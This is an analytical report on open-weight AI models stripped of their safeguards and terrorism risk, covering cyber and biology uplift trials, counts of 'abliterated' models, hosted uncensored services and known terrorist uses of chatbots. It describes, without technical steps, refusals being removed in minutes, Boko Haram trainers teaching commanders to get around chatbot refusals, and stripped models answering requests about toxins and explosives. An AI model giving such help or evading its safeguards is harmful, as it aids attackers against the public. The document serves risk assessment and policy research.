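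Other developers have published little of this kind, but governments have done some testing. The most prominent example is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the two institutes published on July 23, a week after Moonshot AI launched the model as an online service and before its weights came out.

The institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The model started with a foothold inside the network and had to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US systems. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. A second test measured whether models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never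 gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern. Kimi K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing in one suite of attacks, but it had no verified successes in a harder set.

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had directed it and given it initial access. Real networks would often be harder to attack than the simulation, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and an attack route that its builders had deliberately included.

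Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so someone using it for this purpose would apparently not need a copy with its safeguards removed. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them. The gap of 11.5 steps therefore reflects ability alone and overstates the advantage an attacker would get from choosing a closed model.

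The assessment covered only the cyber capability of the version that Moonshot served online, so it provides no evidence about biology. It was also not worst-case testing. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. Breaking into an office network is very different from killing large numbers of people, so these scores are better evidence about crime and disruption than about mass-casualty terrorism.

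### Planning studies

The first trials with people concerned planning. RAND, an American research organisation, published a red-team study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest in 2024. Thirty-six experts, students and novices drew up plans for a large-scale biological attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. The plans did not differ significantly between the groups in how likely they were to work. One model was associated with slightly worse plans and the other with slightly better ones.

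The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its participants used public versions of early models and complained that refusals got in their way, which would not happen with a model stripped of its safeguards. In a trial published the same year, OpenAI avoided this problem by giving a less restricted version of GPT-4 to some of its 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

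Later planning trials found more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw notable uplift when novices used Claude to plan how to acquire biological weapons. This contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. The early trials were very small, some with only eight to ten participants. In 2026 Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists also planned significantly better with its Claude Mythos Preview than with the internet alone, though reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable.

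### Novices on written tests

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study, in which 57 novices worked on difficult questions and design problems from eight sets of biology tests. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy alternated between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 could program and usually did a single task, with or without models. The models were mostly from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for part of the study, Claude Opus 4.

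Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert results, they also outscored experts who had only the internet. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time.

The multiple also makes the novices seem more competent than they were. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts their accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them. If those figures are right, the novices still got most questions wrong even with models.

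The models often did better than the people using them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports average scores on a virology troubleshooting test of 22% for experts, 28% for novices with models, and 55% to 61% for the latest models alone. Those models were newer than the ones the novices had, which explains some of the difference. But the novices evidently did not use much of the help available, because they asked the wrong question or did not recognise the right answer.

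Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. For such questions, a model stripped of its safeguards might therefore have added little to what closed models already provided.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to physical work. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, and received training only in safety and the basics of using language models.

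The tasks used a harmless virus to imitate how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three core tasks involved growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants with AI access could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

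| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
| All three core tasks, actual result | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

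P is the probability of seeing an advantage at least this large if the models made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05.

The main result doesn't show that models made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but with the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

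Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI assistance made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a test specified in advance. A 2025 pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory also found a small, non-significant advantage for people with a model.

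The trial's results are relevant to open-weight models even though its participants used closed ones. The altered gpt-oss performed about as well on SecureBio's tests as o3, one of the models available in the trial. A novice with a copy of gpt-oss stripped of its safeguards in 2025 would probably have gained no more than the participants, who could also consult several other leading models.

A real attacker would also have had more to do, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately. But participants had only eight weeks, and someone committed to an attack might keep trying for years.

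### Practical skill

Part of the explanation is tacit knowledge, the skills and judgement that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, gives the example of moving a small amount of liquid with a pipette, a precise dropper. The result depends on the angle of the tip, the thickness of the liquid, the speed of the hand and the humidity of the room. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. A model can list these factors, but the student still has to develop a feel for them. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it let them watch someone do the work.

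Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without a teacher and learn to follow a protocol reliably in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience is poor protection.

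The trial's results give each side some support. More than half of the people with only the internet grew cells, which the researchers had expected novices to find difficult. This fits the view that basic skills are fairly easy to acquire. But fewer than 7% completed all three core tasks, even with a working laboratory and two months of nearly daily practice.

A long sequence of tasks also makes success less likely. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, calculates that someone with a 50% chance at each of seven necessary steps has less than a 1% chance of completing them all:

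0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.8%

Perfect help with one step would only double this, to 1.6%. A model could therefore be excellent at the reading and planning parts of the work and still hardly change the final outcome. This is one way a model can score high on tests but have only a weak effect in trials.

The same calculation gives a more worrying result if help improves every step. Raising each chance from 50% to 60% would increase the overall chance to 2.8%, about 3.6 times the original. A person who could try every step twice at the original odds would succeed about 13% of the time. These figures are only illustrations, since real steps are not equally hard and a person who is good at one is likely to be good at others.

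Written tests also differ from use by novices because experts write the questions, which give the model the relevant facts in the right vocabulary. A novice has to work out what to ask and then judge the answer. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

### What stronger models could change

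Wrong answers may have mattered more in the trial than its first analysis suggested. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. The DNA task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people with models who ordered materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but many had ordered right and wrong materials together. Only 29 then used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 completed the task.

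The success rate in the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count. If better advice had led all 60 people to choose correctly and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. This estimate may be too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Still, it shows how much a more accurate model could improve results without improving anyone's practical skills.

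Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They think a trial with newer models could find greater uplift. Users may also become more proficient. In the 2025 trial, 40% of people with access to models never uploaded a picture, though neither uploading more pictures nor using the models more was clearly linked to success at growing cells. Software that guides a novice through each stage, or equipment that automates some of the handling, could matter more than either of these.

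A new trial would need enough people, or enough time, for more than a handful to finish. Including people with some training would be particularly useful, since a graduate student who can recognize a wrong answer may benefit more than a beginner. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial found weak evidence of this. All these trials concern biology, so they don't show how much models help with chemical weapons or explosives, which pose different practical obstacles.

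Trials are also slow. In an essay published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, one of the people who ran the Active Site trial says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of work. Four leading models came out while the trial itself was running. The essay proposes running such trials about every six months and relying on quicker tests in between. This makes sense, it adds, only when a company can tighten safeguards after a worrying result, so the approach does not work for open-weight releases.

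## How many stripped models circulate and who can run them

Thousands of stripped models are free to download, and many are small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Nobody knows how many people use them, because the public data covers files and downloads, and people run the models in private.

### Counting repositories

Most counts are of repositories on Hugging Face. A repository is a page with its own files, usually for one model, but several people may upload the same model in different formats.

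*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched model names, tags and descriptions for 18 terms and kept only models that generate text. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from a few known examples and traced which models people had made from which others. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) used 55 search terms, listed everything 15 prolific uploaders published, and used a language model to sort the results. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026) and two CBS News reports give simpler counts.

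| Date | Source | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (publication) | Lin and colleagues | Links between related models | over 11,000 models |
| September 2025 | Sokhansanj | 18 search terms | 8,608 repositories |
| March 2026 | 10a Labs | 55 search terms, 15 uploaders' full output, then sorting | 12,360 repositories |
| May 2026 | WXXI News | Models listed as "abliterated" | over 6,000 |
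| Autumn 2026 | CBS News | One search term, "abliterated" | more than 8,000 |
| Late September 2026 | Tech Against Terrorism, via CBS News | Repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards | more than 29,000 |

The counts in the second and last rows come from different searches, so they don't show that the number more than tripled in a year. Sokhansanj's terms included "roleplay", which also catches models made for writing fiction. 10a Labs added Chinese and Japanese terms, found 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% of them as false hits. A search for one word misses every stripped model that goes by another name, and no keyword search finds a model whose uploader doesn't say it was stripped.

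The two counts of "abliterated" models are probably the most comparable. WXXI News reports about 600 such models in 2024, so the number rose tenfold by May 2026 and by roughly another third by autumn. Some of that rise may have occurred only because more uploaders started using the word.

There are far fewer distinct models than repositories. Of 10a Labs' 12,360 repositories, only 3,471 held original stripped models. Another 8,164 held compressed copies of them, and the rest held harmful training data or blends of several models. Originals made up about a fifth of the 17,727 candidates. If the same share of Tech Against Terrorism's 29,000 were originals, there would be about 5,700. This is a rough guess, since the two searches probably differed and nobody checked 10a Labs' automatic sorting by hand.

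Stripped models are also a tiny part of what Hugging Face hosts. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on February 28, 2026, so 10a Labs' total was under half of one percent. But production sped up after software that automates the stripping came out in late 2025. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

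### Downloads and users

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 repositories, about a tenth of which had no download figure. For comparison, one unmodified Alibaba model had 38.4 million.

Neither number measures how many people were involved. Someone who changes computers may download the same model again, and a rented machine may download a new copy each time it starts. The figures also leave out anyone who gets the file from a friend or another website. Hugging Face publishes no count of individual users, and Sokhansanj notes that copies uploaded by third parties may not require the login that the original developer asked for. The 43 million downloads could have come from a few hundred thousand heavy users or many millions of occasional ones, and the figure doesn't show why anyone downloaded a model.

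### How quickly stripped copies appear

Tech Against Terrorism told CBS News that stripped versions of popular open-weight models appear online less than three days after release. In the summer of 2026, it found copies advertised as a stripped Alibaba model within a day of the model's release. The researchers ran one of these copies on a laptop, and it answered requests about a biological toxin and explosives, which is stronger evidence than the advertisement alone.

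In May 2026, the *Financial Times* and Alice, a company that sells safety testing to AI developers, investigated the removal of refusals from open-weight models. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, their report as republished in The Irish Times, says that the *Financial Times* removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. Altered models then responded to requests involving biological weapons, malware and child exploitation, and a version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing a toxic gas in a crowded indoor space. Alice says it also compared six families of models with their stripped copies on 110 dangerous requests in six categories.

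The investigation is good evidence that a person without special training or equipment can now do this. It is weaker evidence of danger, because it's unclear from the published account how many answers were correct. Google replied that the technique is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it tests its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it withholds models that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently reduce the risk.

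The developer of the software that the newspaper used claimed to have stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The developer also said that people had used the software to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. 10a Labs' figures suggest that only about 800 original models made with the software had appeared by early March. The developer's count probably includes repackaged copies, unless production grew extremely fast in the spring.

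### One team alters the model and others download it

Tse and colleagues divide the people who could make use of a frontier open-weight model into four tiers:

| Tier | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run a model with existing software and use tricks that others have published, but not alter the weights |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine with public tools |
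| Professional teams | Retrain a whole model and build more capable systems around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data and computing power comparable to the developer's own |

These differences in skill matter much less once someone in a higher tier publishes a stripped copy, because ordinary users can then download it. The developer therefore has to consider what the most capable person willing to share the result could do, even if such people are rare. Tse and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities should cause concern at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

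Only one team also has to pay to strip a model if it publishes the result for others to use. Anthropic estimated that stripping the smaller version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 took about $4,400 worth of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. That would deter many individuals, but the *Financial Times* experiment suggests that even ordinary users may now be able to strip small models themselves.

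10a Labs found a similar division of labour on Hugging Face. It identified at least 1,055 accounts that published original stripped models and at least 1,011 that repackaged them. Only 24% of the first group also repackaged models. The repackagers mostly compress models, storing each weight less precisely so that the file fits on a smaller machine. On average, each original had 2.4 compressed copies. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, while 61% of the accounts publishing originals had published only one model.

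Stripped models are hard to remove because people copy them. One of the three largest repackaging accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but copies of its files remain elsewhere. The compressed versions may be downloaded less than their number suggests. In an earlier version of Sokhansanj's study, nearly half of the repositories with usable format data held compressed models, but these drew about 10% of the recorded downloads. The labels were incomplete, so the true share could be higher.

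### What hardware a stripped model needs

Memory is usually the main constraint. The minimum is roughly:

memory = number of weights × memory used for each weight

The most common model size in Sokhansanj's survey was 8.1 billion weights. At the usual two bytes per weight, a model of that size needs about 16 gigabytes (GB) of memory, which Sokhansanj considers within reach of mid-range graphics cards. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it needs about 4 GB and can run on some phones, though compression may reduce its accuracy. 10a Labs found that 41% of the repositories in its survey held models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

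The stripped models that are easiest to run tend to contain less knowledge, which matters more for biology or chemistry than for persuasion. LBC reports that a stripped model small enough for a phone gave Tech Against Terrorism numbered steps for training a child to become a terrorist.

Large models need much more hardware. Tom's Hardware estimates that GLM-5.3 needs 306 GB for its weights and about as much again to keep track of long conversations. It suggests eight data-centre chips, which would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy. A model with 2.8 trillion weights would need about 1,400 GB even at half a byte per weight. Hadley, in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), accepts that an individual could not run a model of that size on hardware at home.

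Renting is much cheaper. At the price Tom's Hardware quotes, eight chips cost about $30 an hour, so four hours would cost about $120. The article still calls the expense a major hurdle and calculates that 100 million tokens of output would cost $8,422. Producing that much would take eleven and a half days of continuous output, far more than someone asking for advice would need. A group planning a long automated cyberattack would face costs closer to $8,422. For an individual, setting up the model may be a greater obstacle than the price, and the rental company would have a customer account and a payment to show investigators.

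### Stripped models as a hosted service

Hadley argued in July 2026 that a model's size is only a logistical barrier, which would disappear once someone with the right equipment offered a stripped frontier model as an online service. A start-up in Palo Alto, California, did something close to this in September. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, it sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. GLM-5.3 is far more capable than anything that runs on a phone.

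Customers can use the altered model through a web browser or connect their own software to it. SC Media reports that the company wants to help security staff imitate attackers, offers optional filters and is working on preventing violence, but lacks robust identity checks. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, predicts that people will use such models to cause harm.

Such services were rare a year earlier. In October 2025 Sokhansanj looked through 529 models on a large marketplace for hosted models and found only one uncensored one. The services can also be very cheap. 10a Labs describes another company that sells access to a smaller uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens.

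A hosted service gives people with no equipment or technical skill a much more capable model than they could run themselves. But the company running it could log requests and close accounts, like any inference provider. Whether it does so depends on its policy and the law where it operates. A cautious attacker might still prefer to run a weaker model at home.

### Legitimate uses

Jernite's objection to equating "abliterated" with "harmful" has merit, because stripped models have legitimate uses. A refusal can block a security researcher who needs to reproduce an attack to fix a flaw. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from counterterrorism, where military staff often have to study terrorist tactics to defend against them. Worst-case testing also requires someone to make a stripped model. According to SC Media, some cybersecurity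 firms find stripped models valuable for simulating advanced attacks, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models.

10a Labs examined 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend these models to find out what people build with them. A language model sorted the projects without human checks. It classified 37% as general chatbots, 16% as cybersecurity tools and 16% as document-processing software. It also classified 25% of the projects as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers had designed them for purposes such as fraud, hacking or malware, and the other 75% as ambiguous. The figures cover only software that people chose to publish. They suggest that malicious use is common but don't show what share of all users intend harm, and 10a Labs did not report a separate category for terrorism.

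The label isn't a reliable guide to behaviour either. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models on 50 unsafe requests. They complied with 80% on average, compared with 19% for unmodified models, but still refused or failed to answer about a fifth.

Jernite's point is a good reason not to assume the worst of everyone who downloads a stripped model, but it is less convincing as an argument for unrestricted access. The security firms and the military analysts' employers in these examples could prove who they are to a supplier, but a free public copy is also available to people who could not.

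## What terrorists are known to have used

Models stripped of their safeguards are easy to obtain, but there is very little public evidence that terrorists have used them. Most known cases involve ordinary hosted chatbots such as ChatGPT. Terrorists may prefer these chatbots, or investigators may find hosted chatbot use much easier to detect.

### Boko Haram

The fullest account of an armed group using AI comes from Nigeria. Boko Haram's insurgency is in its 17th year and has killed more than 35,000 people, according to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and JAS, short for its Arabic name. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, studied both in *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* (July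 2026), conducting 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria.

Researchers had previously relied mostly on what such groups posted in internet forums and Telegram channels, which shows more about their propaganda than their planning. In Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, Juelich says it took a lot of trust-building to get people to talk, even though she had worked on the case for almost a decade.

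Press reports give different dates for the interviews. Premium Times, which reviewed the 93-page study, and Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) both give 2025 and 2026. Modern Ghana dates the latest interviews to mid-2025. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, but that may be the period the former members were describing, not when they were interviewed. Whichever dates are right, the testimony is mostly about chatbots that companies have since replaced.

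The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that foreign operatives, some linked to Islamic State, came to ISWAP's camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders to use these tools. Around 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops, paid subscriptions and virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. They also set up accounts and taught the commanders how to phrase requests and get around refusals. Members of JAS said they had received training from other jihadist contacts.

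Both factions then created AI units. NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI* reports that these included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers, and that a former JAS commander described a unit of 23 people working in a solar-powered room. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. They sent their questions to a commander or the unit, who consulted a chatbot and sent back an answer.

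Former members said they used AI to identify captured weapons, improve explosives, arm drones, keep operations secret, plan attacks and work out afterwards what had gone wrong. One said the group had learned that it sometimes made sense to send 20 fighters where it used to send 200. Another described a commander who uploaded images from a fighter's chest camera to ChatGPT during a battle and relayed new instructions. Some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but the uses of AI they described were conventional.

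The chatbots sometimes refused, so trained users tried the techniques they had learned, asked the foreign trainers for help or switched accounts. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that the interviews fit his own research, in which AI mostly improves what groups can already do and is less likely to produce new kinds of attack.

### How far to trust the testimony

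The study contains no chat logs, records from AI companies or forensic evidence, and Premium Times found that many of its central claims could not be independently verified. Juelich acknowledges this and says the study documents former members' belief that AI made them more effective, but cannot determine whether it did.

This evidence has other limits. The 57 interviews were with 27 people, so repeat interviews could test whether a person's account was consistent but did not add witnesses. Few members were allowed to use the tools, so an ordinary fighter's account of what a chatbot said would have been second-hand. Enthusiasm probably also affected some memories. One former member told Juelich, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on," while others described refusals.

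It is especially hard to tell whether AI improved the explosives. Juelich thinks knowledge of AI travels between jihadist groups by the same routes as knowledge of weapons and drones. If the foreigners who taught commanders to use chatbots also taught them about explosives, or if the bomb-makers got more practice, the explosives could have improved without AI, even if a former member sincerely credits the chatbot.

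The evidence that the factions used chatbots regularly is much stronger than the evidence that chatbots made them deadlier. Several people from rival factions described training, units and rationed access, which are easier to remember accurately than what a chatbot said. They could have invented all of this only if they had coordinated their stories or the interviewer had led them heavily.

### Were any of the six tools open-weight?

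Some of the tools are closely related to open-weight models. DeepSeek publishes the weights of the models behind its chatbot. Meta published the weights of the Llama models that Meta AI ran on during the years in question. xAI has released the weights of older versions of Grok. OpenAI and Google publish separate open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma, but not the weights of the main models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Claude has no open-weight version.

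The former members nevertheless described online services. They mentioned accounts, subscriptions, blocked users and disguised locations, which matter only when someone else runs the model, and none of them is reported to have described running a model on the group's own machines. A commander who asked DeepSeek's chatbot for advice was using an open-weight model, but through a service that DeepSeek controlled.

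The study shows that an organised group could keep using hosted AI services despite refusals and bans, at least with the safeguards of the time. It also suggests that the factions had little need for a model stripped of its safeguards, since ordinary models answered enough of their questions.

### Individual plots

The best-known cases outside Africa also involve hosted chatbots. In January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* (Kuzmina, 2025) reports that he had used generative AI tools, including ChatGPT, to help plan it. That May, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. *Prompted to Harm* (Solea, 2025) reports that before the attack he sent a newspaper a manifesto allegedly written with ChatGPT's help. The Algemeiner's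 *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes a March 2025 attack in Israel in which a teenager consulted ChatGPT.

All of these cases involved ChatGPT, a closed model, but its role varied widely. Help writing a manifesto may bring an attacker more attention without making the attack easier to carry out. GNET looked at three early cases, including Las Vegas and Pirkkala, and found no evidence that AI had provided a capability that would have been hard to get elsewhere. It also doubted whether at least two of them were terrorism.

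The shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada, shows how such cases become public. OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker, Jesse Van Rootselaar, for breaking its usage rules. It had not told the police, because it judged that the conversations did not show credible and imminent planning. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. ASIS International reports that a lawsuit alleges OpenAI knew about long-range planning for a mass-casualty attack and did nothing. The shooting was not necessarily terrorism, but people can debate what OpenAI should have done only because the company had an account to ban and conversations to review.

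As with Boko Haram's accounts, the ban did little good here. A provider's records are more useful when somebody acts on them before an attack, and an attacker can defeat a seemingly strong control by opening a new account.

### Counting the cases

Besides its benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of incidents. As of July 2026, the tracker listed more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths.

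The tracker's stated rule is to include cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", which Hadley applies to real plots and attacks in *Guardrails Under Test*. Tech Against Terrorism describes the tracker in its press release as covering public cases of "terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence", so it may include school shootings and similar attacks without a clear political aim. The rule seems to exclude groups that use AI only for propaganda, but it is less clear whether help with a manifesto would count.

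Deaths can be "linked to" AI without AI having caused them. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about the opening hours of a market, then drives a van into the crowd and kills five people. All five deaths would be linked to AI, even if he could have found the hours on the market's website. To attribute deaths to the chatbot, an investigator would have to show that without it the attacker would have failed, killed fewer people or never tried. Chat logs can help with the first two if they contain something that the attacker used and could not easily have found elsewhere. It is much harder to establish whether someone would have acted without a chatbot's encouragement, even with a complete log.

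The total could also be too low. A list of public cases depends on police, courts, companies or journalists revealing that AI was involved. It would probably miss most of the uses that Juelich's interviewees described, which came to light only because she asked. Hadley points out that prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier and cover only cases that led to a charge.

The lag also affects how trends should be read. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reports a sharp rise in such cases. More attackers were surely using chatbots by then, because more people in general were. But police had also had time to learn to check suspects' chatbot histories, so it is unclear how much of the rise in reported cases is due to each.

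The figure of 11 tools shows that the problem extends beyond ChatGPT, but not how many of the tools used open-weight models or how many attackers ran such a model privately.

### Signs of open-weight use

The clearest example of an extremist using a model with its safeguards removed comes from Tech Against Terrorism's October 2026 report. LBC says that a self-identified Nazi gave such a model a persona and sold it as a chatbot for $14.88. The price refers to two numbers that neo-Nazis use as a code.

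According to CBS News, the report found no other use by terrorists or extremist groups. This must refer only to stripped models, or at least to the models tested, because the same organisation's tracker lists dozens of cases involving AI.

The chatbot shows that an extremist was willing to package such a model for others. It is not known how many people bought it or whether any of them planned violence. Its abilities are also a little uncertain. LBC says the chatbot answered questions about explosives and biological toxins and wrote a tribute to a named terrorist. CBS News attributes the same three results to the stripped Alibaba model that researchers ran on a laptop. The chatbot may have used that model, or LBC may have merged two separate findings.

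A second case is weaker. In January 2026 the Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online* described a post in a pro-ISIS chatroom on Rocket.Chat, a messaging platform. A user shared what appeared to be a conversation with a service called Uncensored AI about the explosives needed to destroy a well-known building. The user also claimed that the paid version, which accepted cryptocurrency, would explain how to make any explosive. The free version did not provide step-by-step instructions when the Project's researchers asked for them.

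The user may have been boasting, and the free version may differ from the paid one. The service's name suggests an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, but a company can also give a closed model unusual instructions and call it uncensored. Either way, the user reached the model through someone else's website.

In the third example, the model has public weights but is not a chatbot. GNET reported in July 2025 that an Islamic State supporter had used Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, to produce the text for English subtitles on a propaganda video. It is unclear whether the supporter ran the model privately or through a website, but the difference hardly matters here, because Whisper has no refusals to remove and turning speech into text is not a dangerous ability. The case does show that extremists will use a model with public weights when it is convenient.

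### What extremists recommend to each other

Extremists' own advice is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on a provider's records. Supporters of Islamic State have discussed AI on Rocket.Chat since at least March 2024, when a news bulletin with AI-generated presenters appeared there after the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall. GNET reports that in April 2025 the Qimam Electronic Foundation, a pro-Islamic State media outlet, shared a guide to AI tools and their privacy and security risks.

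According to Alice, the outlet has since promoted Lumo, a privacy-focused assistant from the Swiss company Proton, with material in English and Bengali. Harici's *ISIL orders supporters to master AI as a religious obligation* reports that Islamic State's Afghan branch warned its readers about models supposedly connected with the Israeli military and recommended Brave Leo, an assistant built into a web browser, for "sensitive queries".

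Both assistants have used open-weight models but run on their providers' computers. These groups plainly worry about surveillance, which is the main reason a terrorist might want a private model, yet they have pointed their followers to somebody else's service. They seem to want a provider that keeps less information. Using one requires no technical skill, but it means trusting the provider's promises.

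These recommendations are only a few examples. Someone running a model at home with its safeguards removed might also have good reason not to mention it in a chatroom where police could be reading.

### Why the record would favour closed models anyway

Evidence outside the provider's records can also reveal that someone used a closed chatbot. A suspect's phone may contain the app, an email about the account or a record of a payment to the company. After an attack, lawyers and journalists know which company to question.

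A private model may be hidden on an encrypted disk, and the software that runs it may not save conversations. An investigator could also find the model and not recognise it. People who take the trouble to run a model privately are probably more careful in general, so police may be less likely to catch them.

This could strongly distort the record. Suppose, for example, that the plotters in 40 plots use closed and open-weight models equally often.

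| | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Plots | 20 | 20 |
| Share in which investigators identify the tool | 75% | 10% |
| Plots in the public record | 15 | 2 |

The record would show closed models in 15 of 17 cases, or 88%, although their true share was half. The other 23 plots would be missing from the record or appear with no AI tool named.

The record of 15 known cases involving closed models and two involving open-weight models is little evidence of which kind terrorists prefer unless we know roughly how often investigators identify each. If they identified open-weight models in 50% of the plots that used them, the two known cases would suggest about four such plots in total. If they identified only 5%, the two cases would suggest about 40, twice as many as used closed models.

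Even a record with no open-weight cases would be possible. If each of the 20 open-weight plots had an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance of finding none would be:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

But this explanation becomes less convincing as the record grows. If there were 40 open-weight plots and the detection rate were still 10%, the chance of finding none would be about 1.5%. To still believe that both kinds were equally common, one would have to assume a much lower detection rate. At 2%, for example, investigators would miss all 40 plots about 45% of the time.

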